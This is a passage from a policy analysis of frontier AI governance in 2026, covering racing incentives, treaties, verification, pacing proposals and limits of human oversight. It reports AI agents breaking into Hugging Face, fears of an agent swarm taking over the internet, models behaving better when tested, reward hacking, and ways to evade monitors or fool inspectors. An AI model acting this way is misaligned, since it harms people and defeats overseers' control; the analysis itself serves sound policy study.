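| A regulates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B regulates, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by regulating. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and only 1 by regulating. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both countries race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both regulated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

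If A and B sign a declaration promising to regulate, the numbers in the table don't change, so both still do best by racing. A penalty can change this. Racing always gains a country exactly 1, so a country that expects to lose more than 1 for it will regulate instead. The expected loss is the chance of detection times the penalty, so the penalty has to be more than 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and more than 10 if they catch a tenth. A penalty of 10 is far more than anything else in the game is worth, and B may doubt that A would ever impose it, so a harsh penalty can't easily make up for poor detection.

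The countries can impose the penalty themselves, without a court, if they make this choice every year. If B races, A can punish it by racing too from the next year on. B then gains 1 once and loses 1 every year afterwards. But A has to notice the cheating first, and the threat won't deter B if a one-year lead is enough to win for good.

The table misleadingly assumes that racing is good for the country that does it. An AI system that escapes its developer's control in A can harm people in both A and B. Suppose each country that races imposes an expected loss of 1.5 on both countries. If B regulates, A then gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by regulating. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −0.5 by regulating. Regulating is the best choice in both cases, even without inspectors or penalties.

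Whether governments race therefore depends a lot on how dangerous each thinks racing is. If both believed the expected loss was 1.5, they would hardly need a treaty, but a government that thinks it's 0.2 will race. Scientific evidence that both sides trust could do more to prevent a race than a declaration.

### What countries have agreed so far

| Effort | How long it took | Does it bind anyone on the control of frontier models? |
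|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Four between November 2023 and February 2026 | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | About two years of negotiation, up to May 2024 | It binds countries that ratify it, but has no specific rules for frontier models |
| Network of national AI institutes | Six months from the plan (May 2024) to the first meeting | No |
| UN scientific panel | 21 months from the UN's decision in principle (September 2024) to a preliminary report | No |
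| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 21 months from the same decision to the first session | No |
| Joint standards work of ITU, ISO and IEC | 15 months from the same decision to a joint summit in Seoul | No, the standards are voluntary |

The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain, where governments listed control among the risks of the most advanced AI. They continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Paris, more than 60 countries, including China, signed a final statement that only acknowledged a need for cooperation on AI governance. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) says even this went too far for the United States and Britain. A year later in New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

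The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the only treaty in the table. It requires countries to make sure that AI respects human rights, and to provide oversight and ways to complain. The treaty sets no tests or limits for frontier models. Countries can exempt national security and have some choice about how to apply the treaty to private companies. The EU and, under President Biden, the United States signed it, but a signatory isn't bound until it ratifies.

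The institutes in the network, which include the British and American ones, compare methods and run tests together. This could make test results comparable between countries, but China isn't a member, and the network can't require companies to submit models.

The UN's scientific panel has 40 members and presented its preliminary report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's findings, including that reliable methods of control lag behind the fast growth in what AI agents can do. The panel's co-chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That seems wise if the aim is for Washington and Beijing to agree on the facts. The panel can also work quickly. It published a brief on the dangers of AI agents in September, about two months after OpenAI's agents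 broke into Hugging Face.

All 193 UN members could attend the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and governments were the only group to rank building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with no frontier developer may understandably care more about getting AI than about restraining it, and ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that nearly a quarter of humanity still doesn't use the internet. But these differing priorities make a strict agreement among 193 countries unlikely soon. The Dialogue is currently due to meet only once more, in May 2027.

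On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asks companies for mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The call isn't binding and doesn't define the thresholds.

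### What do the United States, China and the EU want?

President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that the United States would not let regulation stifle the technology. Reports of the speech differ on an important word. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* has "globalist" in place of "robust". Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out strong rules anywhere, including at home, while opposing "globalist" regulation leaves room for American rules and perhaps for deals with single countries. The "globalist" version fits the administration's actions better, since the administration shut down two American models in June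 and has been negotiating with China.

The United States and China have negotiated quickly. They agreed in May to hold talks on AI, and in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and Beijing calls it AI. The White House gave no date for the channel to start and didn't say which incidents count or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report.

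The channel also depends on domestic laws. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. The US government can't warn China if the company hasn't reported the incident, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law requiring companies to do so.

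Trump and Xi Jinping met again after the speech in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that both thought minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but that they hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he didn't expect this to affect the competition for AI supremacy. The agreement was probably easy to reach because neither country has to build anything more slowly, and "involved" arguably covers a general who approves an AI's plan in ten seconds.

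China is much friendlier to global governance, at least in public. Xi has said AI should be "always under human control" and has called for early warning and emergency response systems. In July 2025, China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Its founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement to establish it a year later (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The organisation has broad aims, such as making AI safe and fair, but the United States isn't a member. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an alternative set of institutions that China wants to build.

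Each country's position suits its place in the race. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. China has reason to refuse a freeze at today's levels because it would preserve the American lead, while the United States has reason to refuse rules that would shrink that lead by spreading the technology. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

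The EU already has its own AI rules and wants global ones, which its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels hopes for an agreement now that the midterm elections have weakened Trump. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress offers an opening, though it would take time.

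This hope seems reasonable for an American law that resembles the European one, but much less so for a treaty. Only the president can negotiate and ratify a treaty for the United States, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Two thirds of the Senate, or 67 senators, also have to consent, and Democrats will have 56. The US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, has said that Washington won't let others regulate American companies so much that it can't outpace China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*.

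### What could inspectors check?

Large data centres are the easiest thing to find. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them need about 29 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

With cooling, these chips would draw around 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and the cooling equipment, and somebody has to supply the power. But training a model with 10^24 operations takes only 1,000 chips over the same time, drawing about 1.4 megawatts, and those chips could fit unnoticed in an ordinary warehouse. Newer chips do the same work with less power, and a determined government could spread a large training run over many small sites.

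Governments could also track the most advanced chips, because very few factories can make them. They could register each chip at the factory, record which data centre it goes to, and send inspectors to check that it is still there. But smugglers have already moved some restricted chips into China, and China is building up its own chip industry, whose output outsiders couldn't count without Beijing's help.

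Even an inspector standing in the data centre can't easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the same machines can do both. The inspector would need records from the chips themselves, and the host would worry that foreigners were stealing its secrets, especially now, when suspicion is high.

Testing models has a similar problem. A government could give inspectors a weak model and hide a stronger one. Inspectors could use digital fingerprints to check whether the model they tested matches the one on the servers, but only if the host gave them access to the servers and showed them every model. Even if the host is honest, the model might behave better when it detects a test.

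Some parts of AI development leave almost no trace. A better training method may be a few pages of code. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox.

In September, Dario Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that countries start with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for countries to evaluate each other's frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He was right to ask for both. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for years afterwards.

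### How long does a treaty take?

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is about the most encouraging precedent. Governments began negotiating it in December 1986 and signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. That took 25 months, which is quick for a treaty. If the time horizon of AI agents doubles every four months, it grows about 76-fold in that time. The 25 months also exclude the long argument before negotiations began. Chemists first warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone.

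Once the Montreal Protocol was in force, its members could tighten it quickly. Under some conditions, a two-thirds vote can lower the limits on gases the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. In June 1990, members replaced a 50% cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the change took effect about eight months later. This method is probably the closest international law comes to updating rules as fast as new data arrives. An AI treaty could use it to change capability thresholds or required tests.

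The protocol also had the two things needed in the race example, a real penalty and good detection. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and anyone can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that one banned CFC was declining too slowly. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Air sampling can't detect a secret AI training run.

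CFCs were also easier to agree on because companies could develop substitutes and no government thought CFCs would decide the balance of power. An AI treaty would require countries to give up something they value much more, so 25 months looks optimistic for one with inspections and penalties.

A weaker body could start sooner. Canada wants a "technology stability board" like the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The G20 set up that board in April 2009, seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, partly by expanding an older forum. The G20 could act quickly because the board only makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has said the proposed board would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December, Solomon said the board was urgently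 needed but wouldn't confirm that it will be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

### Would a few countries or companies be enough?

Perhaps most countries don't need to agree. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power that the UN panel counted, and a deal between two governments is much easier to negotiate than one between 193. The leading companies are also few, and some have proposed limits on their own pace.

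Many people dislike the idea of a deal between Washington, Beijing and a few chief executives because it leaves everyone else without a say. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a few Silicon Valley firms setting the standards and then shutting others out. Gomez competes with those firms, but his complaint is fair. Such a deal might keep AI under the control of some humans while leaving most people with very little.

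A small agreement could also provide only temporary control, because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading models. Suppose the gap is six months, and the leading companies agree to block requests for help with cyberattacks. Six months later, anyone could download a model of about the same ability and remove its safeguards. The agreement would still be useful, because it would give hospitals and banks six months to fix their software.

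If the agreement instead stopped the leaders from building more capable models, the open developers might catch up and take the lead. They would probably slow down somewhat, since they learn from the models ahead of them, but the agreement would eventually have to include them.

China could do a lot about this, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models and Beijing can order them to stop releasing weights. It has little reason to do so, since free models help Chinese companies win users abroad. The United States would have to offer something in return, perhaps better access to chips, but in November it tightened chip restrictions. A deal would also come too late for models people have already downloaded.

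## Would slowing AI down be easier than speeding regulation up?

The gap between AI and the law also shrinks if AI advances more slowly. Suppose an agency needs 24 months to make a rule. If the time horizon of AI agents doubles every four months, it doubles six times in that period, growing 64-fold. If it doubles every eight months, it doubles three times, growing 8-fold. It would also grow 8-fold if AI kept its present pace and the agency finished the rule in 12 months. On this arithmetic, halving the speed of AI narrows the gap as much as halving the time it takes to make a rule.

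A slowdown would help with every rule at once. It would also give safety researchers more time, which matters because even an agency that moves quickly may not know what rules to write. But people would wait longer for new medicines and whatever else better AI might bring.

In March 2023, an open letter asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause. By autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves asking for a slower pace.

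### Amodei's plan

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

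Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous agents from such weak models. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a decent answer to people who ask what anyone would do with the time, although no company has offered to slow down by close to a year.

In the first of the plan's three steps, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could redact anything sensitive for security, legal or business reasons. That exception could be large, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative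 in its October study.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then try to bring in China and other authoritarian states. The evaluators are the only step Anthropic could take without anyone else's agreement, and it committed to them at once. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should set voluntary standards while Congress works on legislation, because passing laws can take time.

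By 30 November, Amodei also wanted a law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for it. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to pace their work at the frontier and observe speed limits meant to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. His most concrete proposal, as described in Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, is for Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has started with its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security work.

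A fixed wait slows development little while each generation takes many months to build, but it would limit the pace if AI made research much faster. However fast the research went, a developer could complete at most about four rounds of AI building better AI in a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. Neither wait limits how much the AI improves in each round.

### How far may AI exceed human ability?

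Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), its first principle is to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, with limits that could rise over time. Its second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

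The first principle goes beyond alignment. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned AI could be out of people's control if it were far beyond their understanding. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they also say that the companies alone shouldn't decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The test for the first threshold would be whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

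The proposal needs a way to tell when a model has reached a threshold, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had made the case for it on 22 November. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For n words (strictly, tokens), it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a model gives the next two words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, and the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. A limit would forbid developers to train a model whose perplexity falls below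 an agreed number until they can monitor such models well enough.

A limit based on perplexity avoids one weakness of compute thresholds. When developers learn to get more from the same computing power, perplexity falls, so the limit still works. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute alone.

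Perplexity is an odd way to compare AI with people, though. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans are worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. AI passed people on this measure years ago, so someone would have to use other tests to decide what level of perplexity means an AI is too far beyond us.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026) also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his scores for four OpenAI models, which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities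 Index.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the industry had agreed on a minimum loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

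Kaplan also worries that a limit on the first stage of training would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's larger models also tend to do better on automated tests of misalignment, so the limit might hold back the better-behaved models. Kaplan accepts that this evidence is weak, because the models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

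Companies could cheat too. A developer could train a model never to write the letter Z. The model would then give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite however capable it was. An inspector would catch that trick immediately, but there may be subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They think a perplexity limit is good, but not as good as other ways of pacing.

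A limit could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress, if leading companies' models behave like the open-weight models Ivanov studied in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov isn't sure they do. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall.

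If growth in the time horizon slowed in proportion, the horizon would grow about 9-fold over the agency's 24 months instead of 64-fold. Given Ivanov's margin of error, it could grow anywhere from 4-fold to 23-fold, and growth would be higher if companies moved their best researchers to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would combine several measures: capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a wait before developers use a model to build its successor. This seems more sensible than relying on one number, but it's harder to write into an agreement. Two companies could argue for months about how much AI has sped up their research, whereas they can easily compare their models' loss on the same text.

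Kaplan's post also reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is the threshold in California's SB 53. This is a problem for legislators who rely on training compute to decide which models to regulate.

### What have the companies promised?

On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called it "morally binding" and almost like a constitution, but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

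Each company that signed the accord agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. None of the four commitments covers the pace of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

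Two companies say they have slowed down on their own. In September, according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security, and it said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

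UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was due to a higher standard of security and alignment, and that no incident had caused it. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

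At a doubling time of four months, six weeks is about a third of one doubling. Tech Trenches also complains that no outsider saw the original schedule, so nobody can check that there was a delay. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month to protect its weights. That disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. The disclosure also makes the delay look less like a response to the autumn's debate.

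Meanwhile, both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and Fable 5.2 in November. These releases don't contradict his plan, since he never proposed to stop, but customers and competitors have seen little sign of a slower pace.

### Safety standard or cartel?

Antitrust law forbids competitors to restrict supply by agreement, so AI companies that agreed to delay new models could be accused of breaking it. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei has therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let American AI companies coordinate and set safety standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

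The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission suspects the companies of "moat digging", or using safety as an excuse to keep rivals out. That suspicion is reasonable. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing to hold back devices that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers had presented their agreement as cooperation on a public problem, but it made the air dirtier. Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead, so they would also gain from a rule that froze everyone's position.

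Whether the suspicion is fair depends on the agreement's terms. An agreement that all frontier models must pass the same escape test doesn't obviously protect anyone's profits. An agreement that covered prices, or let members decide which newcomers could train a large model, would be much more suspicious. A waiver could allow the first kind of agreement and exclude the second.

Some of this may not need a waiver. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman saw no need to wait for one before starting on safety measures, and that OpenAI already writes a safety case before major reinforcement learning runs. Each company is free to slow down on its own. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to reduce companies' fear of liability. For example, companies can describe a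 planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. But a reassuring answer doesn't stop customers or rivals from suing, and only Congress could protect companies from those lawsuits.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, and concludes that the industry shouldn't set the pace. This seems right if human control includes a society's ability to decide what companies build.

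### Would China catch up?

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. That reading had some basis, because Amodei would slow American companies only as far as their lead over China allows, and he wants to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips out of China.

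The worry is that China would catch up if the US slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China 6 to 7 months behind. By a simple calculation, if American companies went at half speed and Chinese companies didn't slow down, a lead of 6.5 months would last 13 months.

But Chinese companies would probably slow down. They train on American models' answers, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and read American research. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the American lead, though probably not to eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

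These are one analyst's untested estimates, but they weaken the claim that an American slowdown is pointless without a treaty. They suggest the United States could slow down for several months on its own, while the extra year or two that Amodei mentions would probably need China's cooperation.

### Is a slower pace enough?

Slowing AI down would not by itself produce regulation. Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years later there is still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report. AI had little to do with that delay. If legislators respond to extra time by relaxing, as people often do when a deadline is postponed, regulation will remain about as far behind AI as it was before.

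The institute raises a related problem with OpenAI's plan for federal testing, which would let a developer release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline. Suppose the testers can examine four models a year and companies release eight. Halving the pace of releases would let the testers examine every model without hiring anyone, but only if the government kept its capacity to test four a year. A slowdown is most useful to agencies that are already doing the work but can't keep up.

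Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is racing to superintelligence to set a good example. The Team Human campaign, described in Hiscott and Hendrycks' *AISN #83* (2026), demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Some people want a complete halt to superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. They generally accept that a halt would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, end America's lead and require intrusive inspections, but they think racing is worse.

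Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely disaster is. Amodei believes careful engineering can make the risk very small, in which case a slower pace is enough. But if nobody can yet build superintelligence safely at any speed, a two-year delay only postpones the disaster, unless researchers solve the problem in the meantime.

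A ban on recursive self-improvement falls between pacing and a halt. No bill in Congress appears to contain one, though Amodei's speed limits have a similar purpose. Such a ban would be hard to define. Anthropic has defined full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor entirely by itself. If a law banned only this, a company could automate nearly everything and keep one employee to approve the results. Banning any use of AI in AI research would be clear, but it would outlaw tools that every developer already uses. A mandatory wait is easier to enforce than either ban, since it only requires checking dates and computer logs.

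### From a promise to a rule

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, describes four ways to get developers to pause when a model turns out to be dangerous. In the weakest, they pause voluntarily under public pressure. They could also agree among themselves to pause, or hire the same auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests. In the strongest, the law requires the tests and the pause. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI are still the weakest kind.

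Companies face the same prisoner's dilemma as countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to hopes for AI, so the temptation to cheat is large. But unlike countries, American companies answer to a government that can inspect them all and punish those that cheat, which makes a domestic slowdown much easier to enforce than a treaty.

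Embedded evaluators would be a good start. Suppose the law required a 90-day wait, and on day 40 an evaluator saw in the logs that a developer was using its new model to design the next one. At present the evaluator could publish this, perhaps with parts blacked out, and the company could end the contract. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator that can order the bank to change. The evaluator would need protection from dismissal and a legal duty to report to an agency that could fine the company more than it gained from cheating.

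A voluntary pause in biology led to federal rules within 23 months. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied and met at Asilomar in California the following February. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the laboratories it funded. This worked partly because the government was paying for the research and could withdraw the money. Few of the scientists had investors, and the guidelines didn't bind private companies. AI developers raise most of their money privately, so a lasting American slowdown would probably need a statute.

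Slowing AI down is less of a shortcut than it seems, because a bill to do so would have to pass the same Congress. But Congress would need to act quickly only once, and the slowdown would then give agencies more time for every later rule. The bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and he has already rejected a slowdown.

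## If the rules came in time, would people really be in control?

Suppose Congress passed a law tomorrow that required developers to keep frontier models under human control. The law would be in time, but it would work only if developers knew how to comply and inspectors could tell whether they had.

### The lag in safety research

Safety methods are improving, but more slowly than the models they are meant for. In Transformer's February 2026 interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them.

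Roman Yampolskiy, who told the ITU that the science of AI control was mostly nonexistent, doubts that people could fully control an AI much smarter than they are. His paper *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car follows the order literally, it stops in the middle of the motorway. A more sensible car pulls over when it's safe. A cleverer one guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. A car that no longer waits for orders drives to a gym because the passenger could use the exercise. Each successive car leaves less of the decision to the passenger. Yampolskiy concludes that no design offers both full safety and full control.

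The trade-off seems real, but it doesn't rule out useful control. A taxi passenger doesn't fully control the driver but still gets out at the right place, because the driver stops when the passenger insists. It's much less clear whether an AI far more capable than its users would keep accepting that kind of correction. Nobody has proved it either way, and Yampolskiy thinks the burden of proof is on the people who want to build such an AI.

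Some results from 2026 are more hopeful. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working as safety researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If this works on larger models, safety research could speed up too. But people had already defined and measured those ten faults, and the agents can't reduce a fault that nobody has noticed.

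OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) measured how readily a model attacks the computers around it during a hacking test. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT.

OpenAI already had those safeguards and hadn't used them in its own tests, so part of the lag has little to do with science. Other companies may have done the same. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that, according to researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, developers have often not deployed safeguards internally. Legislators can require companies to use the safeguards they already have, even though they can't legislate new discoveries.

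### Can people catch a machine's mistakes?

Many AI rules, including Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, rely on a person to notice when a system goes wrong. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often miss these errors.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues tested this with hiring decisions. They asked 528 people to choose between similarly qualified job applicants of different races. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one race. People who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose all groups at equal rates. Those with a biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

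Training doesn't necessarily stop people from following an AI's mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had just completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included learning to be critical of it. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group got sound advice throughout and scored 84.9%. The other group got advice with errors planted in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%, which suggests that the errors misled some of the doctors despite their training. The trial was small, and real systems presumably make errors less often. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would do better on their own.

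Experience helps people somewhat in resisting an AI's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

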